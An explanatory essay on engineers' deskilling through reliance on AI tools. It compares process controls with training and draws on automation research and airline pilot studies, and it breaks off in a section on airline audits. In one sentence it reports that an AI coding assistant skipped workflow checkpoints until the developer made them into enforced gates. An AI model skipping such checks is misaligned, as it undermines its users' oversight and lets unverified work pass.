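# Remedies for the deskilling of engineers who rely on AI-generated work: process controls and training compared

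## Deskilling, the ability to evaluate, and the two kinds of remedy

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. The term goes back to Harry Braverman, who in 1974 described how skilled work breaks up into standardised tasks that need less expertise. It has come back into use with AI tools that write computer code, run calculations and draft designs. An engineer who works with such a tool spends less time producing work and more time judging the tool's output. This shift is well advanced in software. *Agents That Teach* (2026), a research agenda for coding tools, cites industry reports that AI generates or helps to write about 42% of the code developers commit. The engineer is still responsible for the result. If the engineer can no longer tell whether it is right, an employer can add checks to the workflow to catch bad work, or train people to keep or regain the skill.

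### Three ways to approve a wrong answer

Suppose that an AI tool produces a faulty piece of work and an engineer approves it. Quite different histories can lie behind that approval.

The engineer may have had the skill and lost it. Futurism's *Software Engineers Say They're Losing the Ability to Code* describes an engineer with many years in the job who forgot how to build an API (the interface through which programs exchange data) in Laravel, a common web framework. The engineer said it felt like being back before writing "a single line of code". The account is anonymous and second-hand, so it illustrates deskilling but doesn't measure it.

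Some engineers never acquire the skill, because a tool did the work through which people normally learn it. *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*, by Natali, Marconi and colleagues, calls this "upskilling inhibition" and distinguishes it from deskilling proper. For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. One said that debugging by hand used to involve reading documentation and code with no direct bearing on the fault, and that this built up a model of the whole system. Claude goes straight to the fault, so a junior engineer who has only ever worked that way ends up with a repaired program but no model of the system. A senior engineer in the same study could judge Claude's answers after years of doing the work "the hard way", and thought that someone earlier in their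 career would need deliberate effort to develop that ability. An online forum commenter quoted in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) called this a "Catch-22", because using AI well takes experience that engineers gained by doing the work AI now does for them.

Engineers may also still have the skill but not use it. Another Anthropic engineer compared Claude with Google Maps. At first they asked Claude only for SQL, a database language they did not know, and kept writing Python, which they knew, without help. Now they use Claude the way they use the map on their daily commute, and "just trust that it considered all options". Psychologists use the term automation bias for the general tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, even when contrary evidence is available. TechRadar's *Skills you stop exercising are going to go away* quotes Addy Osmani, an engineer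 at Anthropic, on how it develops: "You read the last answer well, so you skim the next one."

To distinguish these engineers, one could take away the AI tool, warn them that the work contains a fault, and ask them to find it. The engineer who has the skill but isn't using it, like a driver on a familiar commute, would probably find the fault. The one who forgot Laravel might find it after some practice, but the junior would have no earlier skill to draw on. A reminder to check carefully therefore helps only the first engineer, whose skill may also fade without practice.

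### What judging the work requires

Evaluation ability means being able to tell whether work or reasoning is right, and to find what is wrong with it, without relying on the system that made it. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) describes an exam-grading system that one developer built in three working days without writing any code by hand. The paper concludes that code had become abundant and that the scarce thing was knowing whether a result was correct and met the actual need.

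*How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026), the plan for an interview-led study, treats evaluation as judging the code's quality, its fit with intent and requirements, and its design decisions, as well as whether it behaves correctly. A person can be able to judge some of these and not others. One interviewee in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) used AI to build a project with unfamiliar technology and could check what the program did, but not the underlying code. Checking behaviour alone is enough only for the cases someone has tried.

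Judging work is also no easier than producing it. *From Producing to Validating* (2026), on freelance workers, points out that catching a plausible-looking bug can take more seniority than writing the function from scratch. A security engineer at Anthropic recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the sort of idea a gifted junior might have, and only someone with experience would have seen the danger.

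Some engineers doubt that losing coding skills matters. "I just don't need them anymore", said one Anthropic engineer of these fading skills. Most programmers stopped understanding memory management, without much harm, once higher-level languages handled it. This argument is sound for any skill that engineers don't need for evaluating AI-generated work, but nobody has a settled list of those skills. Anthropic also describes a "paradox of supervision", in which supervising Claude requires the coding skills that heavy use of Claude may wear away. The same habit can make an engineer forget how to format a chart, which matters little, and lose the ability to follow why a program fails, which they need to check the tool's work.

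### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why automation tends to cause this. She wrote mainly about control rooms in process plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

She began with the designer, who regards human operators as unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. By then the ordinary responses usually will not work, so the operator needs more skill than average.

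The routine work that the machine took over was also the practice that kept operators skilled. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with few adjustments, and the output reaches its target smoothly, whereas a novice overcorrects and the output oscillates around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has only been monitoring the process may have become a novice again. Such an operator cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction.

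Knowledge also fades without use. Bainbridge argued that people easily recall what they use often, and that they learn how a process behaves only by applying their knowledge and seeing what happens. People remember little of the theory they are taught in a classroom without practical exercises, which limits what that kind of training can do.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happened for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert the operator to a problem, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. The operator must also know how the system should behave. If the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear on what grounds a human should overrule it; Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".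 Calling a supervisor does not help much, because a supervisor who has not practised cannot take over either.

The damage can stay hidden for years because the first people to monitor an automated plant are its former manual operators. Bainbridge wrote that the system is "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

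Bainbridge's argument about knowledge applies to engineering with AI more directly than her points about fast reactions, which take up much of the paper. An engineer reviewing a design seldom has to act within seconds, and Bainbridge thought that people without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) compared software engineers' accounts of working with and without AI. They reported that with AI they break problems into parts less, use the debugger (a tool for stepping through a running program) less, and read documentation less often. Engineers learn how a system behaves by doing these things.

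Bainbridge also remarked that operators who face frequent alarms get plenty of experience through their normal work. By the same reasoning, reviewers stay in practice with a mediocre coding assistant but not with a very good one.

### Process controls act on the work, training on the person

A process control is a rule or mechanism in the workflow that work must pass before anyone uses it. Examples are reviews, sign-offs, automated tests and independent checks, in which someone who did not produce the work reaches a result by a separate route. These controls act on the work, so a good one stops a faulty item, but the engineer who submitted it may learn nothing. A control must also be impossible for anyone to bypass, including the AI. In the grading project of Weber and colleagues, the AI assistant skipped checkpoints until the developer turned them into gates that it could not pass without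 meeting the conditions.

Training is instruction or practice meant to change what a person can do. It includes simulator sessions, refresher courses and periods of work without AI. One Anthropic engineer, for example, sometimes chooses not to give Claude a problem that it could certainly solve. Training does not catch faulty work on the day it takes place.

Some measures combine process control with training. Ed Frederici, chief technology officer of the software firm Appfire, suggests in IT Brew's *How to prevent skill atrophy in the age of AI-assisted coding* that developers give an oral defence of why they accepted what the AI produced. If code cannot be merged until the developer has defended it successfully, the defence acts as a process control, and preparing for it also gives the developer practice.

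Many process controls also depend on the ability to evaluate work, which training is supposed to protect. Manual review, for example, catches only the problems that the reviewer can recognize. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that 89.8% of survey respondents said they always or often verified AI-generated code, and that 78.1% relied on manual review, compared with 46.0% on automated testing.

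### How many errors escape

Simple arithmetic shows how much a decline in engineers' ability to evaluate work affects the finished work. "Author" here means the engineer who submits the work, even if an AI wrote it. A detection rate is the share of flaws that a person finds.

**Errors that get through = flawed items × (1 − author's detection rate) × (1 − reviewer's detection rate on what the author missed)**

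In an invented example, a team makes 1,000 changes to a program, and 50 of them are flawed. The author catches 60% of the flaws, which leaves 20. The reviewer catches half of those, so 10 go undetected.

If both rates are halved, the author catches 30% of the errors and leaves 35, the reviewer catches 25% of those, and about 26 escape. That is more than two and a half times as many as before, because the fractions that the author and reviewer miss are multiplied together.

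The team could try to make up for this by adding reviewers. If each one catches 25% of the errors that reach them, and they miss errors independently of one another, adding three reviewers still lets about 11 errors through. The team would need to add four, for a total of five, to get below the original 10. If the detection rate falls to zero, adding reviewers won't catch any more errors.

The author's rate matters as much as the reviewer's. Developers quoted in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* say that some people who submit AI-generated code do not understand it well enough to evaluate it. That puts these authors' rate near zero. Engineers in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), a longitudinal study, said they were less confident that a colleague understood his or her own code when they knew AI had done much of the work. If the author catches none of the 50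 flaws and the reviewer still catches the original 50%, 25 flaws escape, nearly as many as when both people had lost half their ability.

Independence is the generous assumption in all this. The formula asks for the reviewer's rate *on what the author missed*, and those flaws are no random sample. They have already got past one engineer, so they are likely to be the subtle ones. A reviewer who learned the trade in the same way, uses the same AI tool and has given up the same kinds of practice will tend to overlook the same things, much as Bainbridge's supervisor turns out to be as rusty as the operator. Suppose that half of the 35 flaws which the weakened author missed are of a kind that nobody on the team can recognise any more, and that each reviewer catches 50% of the rest. The first reviewer then still scores 25% overall, exactly as before. The later ones add very little:

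| Reviewers | Errors that escape, misses independent | Errors that escape, half the flaws invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.3 | 26.3 |
| 2 | 19.7 | 21.9 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 18.6 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 18.0 |

In the right-hand column, the total cannot fall below 17.5, however many people sign. These figures are also invented, and how often real reviewers miss the same errors has to be measured. Experimenters have studied a related question by testing pairs of people on faulty automation to see whether a second person offsets automation bias.

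### Why good output does not show that the ability is still there

Managers see developers' output, which is an imperfect guide to their ability. Frederici told IT Brew that if a developer's defect rate goes up, "that person's begun to lose their ability". A rising defect rate is a reasonable warning sign, though it could also come from harder tasks or a worse tool. A flat or falling rate is weak evidence that the developer's ability is intact.

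The escape formula shows why. In the earlier example, the team's two detection rates halved. If the AI has meanwhile improved, so that only 15 of the 1,000 changes are flawed instead of 50, about 8 errors escape. That is fewer than the 10 that escaped before the rates fell, so the team's record looks better. If the team then takes on an unfamiliar kind of project and the tool goes back to 50 flawed changes in 1,000, 26 errors escape.

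Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, describes the same gap in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*: people perform at a high level by "borrowing skills from the AI" without developing those skills themselves. A process control can also hide the gap, since a test suite that catches an engineer's mistakes keeps the product sound whether or not the engineer could have found them. Restoration, the return of a lost ability in a person or team, therefore has to be kept separate from the return of good output. Jacob Sherson, who directs a centre for hybrid intelligence at Aarhus University, expects that deskilling "will be visible only in hindsight" (*The AI Deskilling Paradox*, Communications of the ACM).

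Self-reports also cannot establish whether engineers have lost skill. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that 64.2% of respondents named skill degradation as a problem, but cautions that such answers do not establish any measurable change in ability. The Anthropic engineer who admitted to "for sure atrophying" was confident that the skills "could come back if they ever needed to", but the study did not test this prediction. One easily observed sign, according to Cassidy Williams of the code-hosting company GitHub, is a developer who cannot answer questions about code they have submitted. Stronger evidence requires a direct test, in which evaluators remove the tool or plant a known flaw in its output and count what the engineer finds. When researchers tested endoscopists and accountants without their usual systems, both groups did worse than their ordinary output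 would have suggested.

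## Airline pilots: which skills faded under automation

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, and researchers can switch it off in a flight simulator and count the errors that follow. Such studies distinguish motor skill from cognitive skill. Pilots use motor skill to scan the instruments and move the controls so that the aircraft holds its course, height and speed. They use cognitive skill to keep track of where the aircraft is, remember what comes next, and work out which instrument is wrong when two disagree. An engineer who evaluates AI-generated work relies almost entirely on cognitive skill.

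### Four months without flying

Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained two groups in an aircraft simulator, giving one group twice as much training as the other, and tested both again after four months without practice. Some measures of the participants' control of height, speed and heading had declined by a statistically significant amount, but none by enough to matter in operation. However, participants had forgotten enough of the procedures, the sequences of separate actions that a flight requires, for the loss to matter in practice.

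Both skills had gone unpractised for the same four months, so a difference in practice cannot explain why one lasted better. Studies of working pilots rarely allow such a clean comparison. However, the experiment is mainly evidence about procedures, and forgetting the order of a procedure is a narrower loss than losing the ability to diagnose a fault.

### Sixteen pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator

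Working airline pilots are in a different position, because they fly constantly but automation does much of the flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested what such pilots could still do without automation. Their 16 volunteers, seven captains and nine first officers, all flew the Boeing 747-400 for US carriers. They averaged 17,844 hours of flight time, including 623 in the past year. Each spent about five hours in a NASA simulator, flying into Memphis, an airport new to most of them. A copilot working with the experimenters carried out routine tasks on request but offered no advice and pointed out no problems.

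The motor test compared three levels of automation. At the highest, the autopilot moved the controls. At the middle level, pilots moved the controls themselves but followed the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. At the lowest, they flew on "raw data", reading the basic instruments and deciding on the movements themselves. The flight management computer, which stores the route, supplied the course at all three levels. The table gives the share of assignments on which a pilot made at least one operationally significant error. An error counted as significant if speed was off by more than 10 knots, altitude was off by more than 300 feet, or the course deviation needle reached the end of its scale. A missed approach is a landing that the pilot breaks off to climb away.

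| Phase and type of error | Autopilot | By hand, with flight director | By hand, raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: course | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Arrival: speed | 8% | 23% | 15% |
| Arrival: altitude | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Approach: sideways from the path | not flown | 0% | 6% |
| Approach: above or below the path | not flown | 0% | 13% |
| Approach: speed | not flown | 0% | 6% |
| Approach: altitude | not flown | 0% | 0% |
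| Missed approach: course | not flown | 6% | 13% |
| Missed approach: speed | not flown | 6% | 38% |
| Missed approach: altitude | not flown | 0% | 6% |

Casner and colleagues describe these skills as rusty but largely intact. The exception is speed during the missed approach, where the odds of an error were nine times as high on raw data as with the flight director. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two conditions, but the counts, 12 of 32 on raw data and 2 of 32 with the flight director, make the direction clear.) The missed approach was the busiest phase of the flight, and motor skill that is adequate when the workload is low may not be adequate there.

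In the navigation test, the pilots had to navigate without the flight management computer, using VOR stations, the radio beacons that crews relied on before it. Most could still work the equipment, and only one of the 16 had trouble tuning a station and only one had trouble flying to it. They had more trouble following the chart and keeping track of their progress. Four failed to set the final approach course printed on the chart, three descended below the permitted minimum height, six flew the wrong heading after the missed approach, and seven misjudged where the missed approach should begin. Four pilots missed a total of five descents that they had read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot completed the whole sequence without any of these errors.

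The experimenters also planted three instrument faults, having first disabled the system that warns crews of such failures.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Flew off the assigned path or near a stall | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's own altimeter lagging | 100% | 69% | 75% | 81% |
| Pilot's own heading indicator skewed | 94% | 63% | 38% | 56% |
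| All airspeed readings wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% |

Nearly every pilot said that something was wrong, but about a third then failed to compare the suspect altimeter or heading indicator with the working ones elsewhere in the cockpit. All five who skipped the altimeter comparison left their assigned altitude, as did seven of the 11 who made it. Checking a second instrument therefore did not guarantee that a pilot would act on it in time. When every airspeed reading was wrong, all but one pilot slowed the aircraft until the stall warning went off. Half had at most two warnings before resolving the problem, and the other half had between four and 13.

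Casner told Inside Science that building a mental picture and keeping it up to date, as a pilot must, is "flat-out intellectual work."

### What the pilots' practice and attention can explain

Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once, at the end of a long career with automation. They had no earlier scores for the same pilots and no comparison group that still navigated by beacon, so these tables do not measure forgetting. The tasks also differed in difficulty. A pilot with no reliable airspeed reading anywhere in the cockpit might struggle even with recent practice.

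In a survey of their habits, all 16 pilots said that they had trained thoroughly in flying on raw data and in navigating by beacon. Eleven still switched off the autopilot at least sometimes to keep in practice, though only two also switched off the flight director. None practised beacon navigation. The skill that held up best was also the one the pilots used more, so their results alone cannot show whether motor skill is more durable or had just been practised more. The 1971 experiment, in which neither skill was practised, suggests that motor skill is more durable. Because none of the pilots practised beacon navigation, it was not possible to compare those who did with those who did not.

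Seven pilots said that their airline's refresher training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the three faults no better than the other nine. With groups this small, a modest benefit could easily go undetected. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which would leave a pilot no better prepared for an unfamiliar one.

The paper's evidence on attention is more suggestive. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, or something unrelated. They reported unrelated thoughts in 20% of their answers when the flight management computer was navigating and 5% when they were navigating themselves. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports from a companion study of the same sessions that the pilots' minds sometimes wandered during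 uneventful stretches, although automation is supposed to free a crew to think ahead.

Pilots whose thoughts strayed more often made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (0.76). Hand-flying errors showed no such link. Casner and colleagues infer that pilots keep their cognitive skills if they follow what the automation is doing and lose them if they just let it run. If they are right, attentive supervision is a form of practice. But the correlation could also arise if some people are more distractible, both while monitoring and while navigating, or if pilots with a weak grasp of navigation find it harder to follow the navigation and so drift off. With only 16 people in the sample, the strength of the link is also uncertain. By the standard formula, the 95% confidence interval around 0.56 runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.8.

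Volz argued in *Cognitive skill degradation*, a 2018 master's thesis, that the thinking involved in planning a flight could fade, as physical skills do, once software takes it over. *Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Flight Planning* analyzed the skills involved and described an experiment that placed participants in three groups to test whether those skills decline over time with automation. If the groups start out alike and the experimenter decides who uses the automation, temperament is a much less likely explanation for any gap in skill that develops between them.

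### 126 pilots on a manual approach

In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand on raw data and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that motor skill does erode. The needles in the title are those of the instrument landing system, which uses radio beams to mark the path down to the runway. The display shows how far the aircraft has strayed from that path, sideways and vertically, in units called dots. Pilots must stay within one dot to meet licensing standards.

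The crew roster department of one European airline picked the pilots at random, which matters because confident pilots are more likely to volunteer for a test of their flying. They came from the short-haul Airbus A320 fleet and the long-haul A340 fleet. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, a second analysis of the same flights, give the averages for each group:

| Group | Pilots | Landings flown in past 30 days | Years since flight school | Total flight hours |
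|---|---|---|---|---|
| A320 first officers | 39 | 16.1 | 5.8 | 3,438 |
| A320 captains | 30 | 16.6 | 18.1 | 11,276 |
| A340 first officers | 28 | 2.4 | 12.2 | 7,204 |
| A340 captains | 29 | 3.5 | 24.4 | 14,969 |

In the middle two rows, the A320 captains had left flight school about six years earlier than the A340 first officers, but flew about seven times as many landings a month. If skill faded only with time since training, the A340 first officers should have had the advantage. Haslbeck and Hoermann found that fleet was the strongest predictor of accuracy, and that recent practice predicted it significantly better than time since flight school or total hours flown.

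The pilots flew for ten minutes towards Munich in gusty wind, with cloud down to 270 feet. In the most demanding stretch, between 1,000 and 270 feet, A320 pilots strayed on average 0.12 to 0.15 dots sideways and 0.17 to 0.18 vertically, depending on whether they corrected continually or tolerated a small steady offset. The A340 pilots, who flew long-haul, strayed about twice as far, by 0.24 to 0.28 dots sideways and 0.31 to 0.41 vertically. They also moved the sidestick more. With other factors set aside, fleet accounted for 28% of the variation in all the pilots' sideways inputs and rank for 4%.

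An earlier paper from the same research programme, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), compared only the two ends of the range, 27 A340 captains and 30 A320 first officers. The captains' average error was more than twice the first officers' both sideways (effect size r = 0.73) and vertically (r = 0.74), where 0.5 conventionally counts as large. Seven captains (25.9%) exceeded the one-dot limit at some point, against two first officers (6.7%). Comparing extremes exaggerates an effect size because it leaves out everyone in between. The two groups also resemble their counterparts among the 126 pilots so closely in age, hours and landings that the samples may overlap, so the papers should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

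A more serious difficulty is that the long-haul pilots flew a different aircraft. The A340 is more than four times as heavy as the A320 and lands faster. The researchers reply that Airbus designed the two to handle alike and that the same licensing limits apply to both. That is a reasonable answer for the accuracy results, but they concede that they cannot separate the effect of practice from that of aircraft type in the sidestick results. Having both groups fly both simulators would help settle this.

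### Whether the two studies conflict

The studies mostly measure different things. A pilot who flew the whole approach 0.3 dots off the ideal path would look degraded compared with an A320 pilot at 0.15 dots, but faultless in the 747 study, where a deviation counted as an error only if the needle reached the end of its scale. The 747 study also had no comparison group of well-practised pilots, so it could not have detected a difference of 0.15 dots.

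The two studies' figures are fairly similar where they overlap. Two or three of the 16 Boeing pilots ran the needle to its limit on the raw-data approach, and about a quarter of the A340 captains deviated by more than one dot. So motor skill becomes less precise without practice, but in most pilots it remains good enough to land the aircraft. The Airbus experiments did not test navigation or fault-finding, so they cannot contradict the finding that these skills declined more.

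Pilots are poor judges of their own manual flying skill. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. They believed they were still highly skilled, but their performance on every manoeuvre fell below the standard for a US airline transport licence. Records from ordinary flights offer another check. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* cites data from one operator in which 25 to 30% of pilots began to use a significant amount of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. The landings were not necessarily bad, and without figures from earlier years nobody can tell whether the habit is new.

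### The objection that flying has become safer

Pilots' loss of skill may still matter even though accidents have become rarer. In *Aircraft automation and human performance*, a dissertation that draws on 496 reports from NASA's database of aviation incidents, Hörhager (2025) accepts that accident rates are falling and that pilots mostly think well of automation, but adds that in critical situations it can increase a crew's mental workload and reduce their awareness of what is happening.

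Accidents can become rarer even as pilots' skills fade. If automation failed a tenth as often and crews mishandled four times as large a share of the failures, accidents from those failures would fall by 60 percent. Similarly, a software team whose reviewers have got worse can let fewer errors through if the AI makes fewer of them.

The safety record is therefore a good argument for keeping automation in the cockpit, but it gives little evidence about whether crews can still cope when the automation stops. The accidents that remain suggest that this is a weak point. *Leans Illusion in Hexapod Simulator Facilitates Erroneous Responses to Artificial Horizon* cites an analysis in which over 60% of investigated accidents involved manual handling errors, often around a transition from automated control. That figure cannot show that handling has become worse, because handling errors would account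 for a larger share of accidents anyway if other causes became less common.

Trading crews' skills for automation also makes sense only if failures become rare faster than crews lose the ability to handle them. Nobody can assume this of an AI tool that does well on familiar projects and badly on new ones.

### How far the result carries over to engineers

An engineer checking an AI-generated calculation is much like the pilot with the lagging altimeter. The figure looks plausible, something else disagrees with it, and the engineer has to decide which to believe. The pilots' results suggest that the engineer may well feel uneasy and still use the figure. They also suggest that engineers could still operate their tools well while losing track of what a design or program is doing, just as the pilots could tune a beacon but not keep their place on the chart. The sidestick results have no close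 counterpart in engineering, but they showed that recent practice matters more than total experience. That is a reason to test senior engineers rather than rely on their seniority, though none of these studies showed that the same holds for judgement.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. A flight management computer does a small number of things the same way every time, and its users are trained in how it works. An AI coding tool may produce a different design for the same request, and its mistakes can turn up anywhere. The pilot with a faulty altimeter could see a working one, but an engineer often has nothing to check a result against unless someone produces it independently. Engineers have more time, though, and can rerun a program or look something up. They may also encounter faults more often than pilots do, which would keep them in practice. Some of these differences would raise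 engineers' error rates relative to pilots' and others would lower them, so the pilots' rates cannot serve as estimates for engineers.

*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* draws on the manual-flying policies that regulators urge airlines to adopt. It recommends that surgeons maintain their ability to work without AI and have that ability assessed periodically. Given the evidence from the 747 simulator, the assessment should include finding a fault in the AI's advice, because surgeons' manual skills may last longer than their judgement.

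Casner and colleagues say their findings about motor skill assume that pilots mastered it in the first place, and warn that less thorough initial training could invalidate the results. Every pilot they tested had learnt to fly on raw data and navigate by beacon before using a computer for that work. A junior engineer who has never traced a fault without AI has not had comparable training.

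## Airline pilots: manual-flying rules, monitoring duties and simulator training

Airlines use both process controls and training to keep crews able to take over from automation. The controls include policies on when to fly by hand and a duty for one pilot to monitor the other. Most of the training takes place in simulators, where pilots rehearse emergencies. The loss of Air France flight 447 shows what a crew may need from each.

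### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris entered a thunderstorm off the coast of Brazil. It was at 35,000 feet on autopilot, with two co-pilots at the controls while the captain rested. According to the *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, which sense airspeed, and the speed readings temporarily disagreed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to "alternate law", a mode with fewer protections against dangerous inputs. The co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude while working out which instruments to believe.

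One of the pilots of Air France Flight 447 pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to 38,000 feet and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. At one point the stall warning sounded for 54 continuous seconds, and the aircraft fell at 10,000 feet a minute (Occupational Health & Safety, *AF447 Report Triggers Alarm Bells*, 2011). The pilots never mentioned the warning (AVweb, *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*). All 228 people on board died. Alain Bouillard, the chief investigator, said the co-pilots never understood that they were in a stall (DW, *Pilot error, sensors blamed*, 2012).

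A procedure for lost airspeed readings already existed, but the BEA found that the crew never connected it with their situation. A checklist is a process control, and this one could not help until someone recognised that it applied. Crews can do this, and nearly all the 747 pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested with false airspeed readings eventually did.

The accident also had causes outside the crew's control. The cockpit had no direct display of the angle at which the wings met the air. Airbus and Air France knew the probes were deficient, and modifications to the fleet began two days before the crash.

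The BEA issued ten recommendations in July 2011. Three concerned training in manual flying, and the co-pilots had never been trained to fly manually at high altitude. The final report added 25 more, including calls for better cockpit design and training. Werfelman (2012), in *Expect the Unexpected*, wrote that the training changes were meant to help crews recognise and cope with "unusual and unexpected" developments. That emphasis on recognition fits the accident, in which the crew had a procedure but did not realise they needed it.

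The Air Carrier Training Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ACT ARC), a US advisory group, cites flight 447 as one of three crashes that exemplify every category of monitoring failure. It blames airlines' inadequate monitoring procedures as well as poor training.

### Asking pilots to fly by hand

Pilots can practice manual flying without a simulator by switching off the autopilot on an ordinary flight. In a 2013 notice, *Manual Flight Operations*, the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), encouraged airlines to let crews do this when the workload was low. An analysis of routine flights, incidents and accidents had identified an increase in manual handling errors, and the FAA warned that continuous use of automation could weaken a pilot's ability to recover an aircraft quickly.

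The FAA gave more specific advice in *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017). It recommended that airlines encourage pilots to fly entire departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and possibly whole flights. It also recommended that airlines allow various combinations of equipment, including one with the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight director all off. The captain should decide case by case, considering weather, traffic, tiredness and the crew's experience.

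This is advice, as is the FAA's longer guidance in *Flightpath Management* (2022), which states that it does not have the force of law. None of the three documents requires pilots to fly a set amount by hand in ordinary service. The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

By a rough estimate, a quota of ten hours a month would require about four times as much manual flying as the 747 pilots in the earlier simulator study did. Those pilots flew an average of 623 hours in a year. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), a report by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, whose office audits the FAA, cites FAA officials' estimate that pilots use automation for 90% of flight time, though the officials knew of no industry-wide analysis that confirmed this. At that rate, about 62 of the 623 hours would involve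 manual flying. If two pilots took turns, each would fly manually for about 31 hours a year, or some two and a half hours a month.

A quota also has to specify the right kind of flying. Most of the pilots in that study who flew by hand for practice left the flight director on. Such hours could satisfy a quota while giving a pilot little practice in keeping track of the aircraft's position. The inspector general reports that 30 airline pilots fell short, on average, of the US licence standard when flying without automation, though 80% of them said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet.

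Existing rules require some manual flying and prevent some, for reasons other than keeping pilots in practice. US pilots generally may not engage the autopilot below 500 feet after take-off, so they fly the start of every departure by hand. Above 29,000 feet, where aircraft may fly as little as 1,000 feet apart vertically, airlines require the autopilot because it holds height precisely. Flight 447 was at 35,000 feet when its autopilot disconnected. Pilots therefore get almost no practice on ordinary flights in the conditions its crew faced, and have to get it in a simulator.

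An engineering firm could face the same conflict if it asked staff to work without AI some of the time but required AI on the most demanding projects. Staff would then practise working without AI only on the easier projects.

### Assigning a pilot to monitor

The two pilots in an airline cockpit used to be called the "pilot flying" and the "pilot not flying". In 2003 the FAA began to emphasise the term "pilot monitoring" for the second role, reasoning that it is better to describe pilots by what they are doing. US regulations require airlines to define the monitoring pilot's duties and train crews to carry them out, whereas practice in flying by hand on ordinary flights is only encouraged.

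The FAA says that at any moment one pilot should fly and the other should monitor. The flying pilot remains responsible for the aircraft's path even with the autopilot on, and hands over control before doing anything distracting. The monitoring pilot compares the actual path with the intended one and speaks up when they differ. On an approach, for example, the monitoring pilot calls "one dot high", and the flying pilot answers "correcting" and returns to the path. If the flying pilot doesn't respond to two such challenges, the monitoring pilot announces "I have control" and takes over.

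Standard call-outs reduce the judgement that monitoring requires. The airline decides in advance how large a deviation must be called out, so the monitoring pilot only has to notice it and speak. This also makes it easier for a junior pilot to correct a captain. Call-outs work for height and speed because the intended values are known, but they work less well when the displayed value is wrong.

The FAA recommends "reasonableness checks", in which pilots compare an automated system's inputs or outputs with a rule of thumb or a rough figure. A crew that knows roughly how much runway its aircraft needs can spot a wildly wrong calculation. If something looks wrong, pilots should check other sources if they have time, or otherwise choose a simpler and more cautious option. Engineers could check AI-generated calculations in the same way. But both pilots and engineers need enough knowledge to know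 roughly what figure to expect, and a small error may still look reasonable.

In one sample, pilots failed to notice 44% of errors in entering data or using the automation, according to a 2015 International Air Transport Association document quoted by the FAA. Airliners normally have two pilots, so presumably both missed many of these errors.

Monitoring can also fail because the airline has given the monitoring pilot another task. One operator required a passenger announcement as its aircraft climbed or descended through 10,000 feet, when crews were likely to be changing radio frequencies and receiving new altitude instructions. The announcement distracted one pilot from the flight, and the operator dropped the requirement. A software reviewer who has to answer messages during a difficult review is in a similar position.

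Monitoring may help preserve skill as well as use it. The FAA advises pilots to keep "mentally flying the aircraft" when the autopilot is on, and Casner and colleagues suspected that this kind of active supervision preserves cognitive skill. However, assigning a pilot to monitor doesn't ensure that the pilot is thinking ahead, and an observer may be able to see only the required call-outs.

### What airlines were checking in 2016

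The DOT Office of Inspector General examined how far US airlines taught and tested manual flying and monitoring skills. Its auditors chose nine of 81 carriers at random and interviewed managers, pilots and FAA inspectors between 2014 and 2015. They also read 19 plans for initial simulator training.

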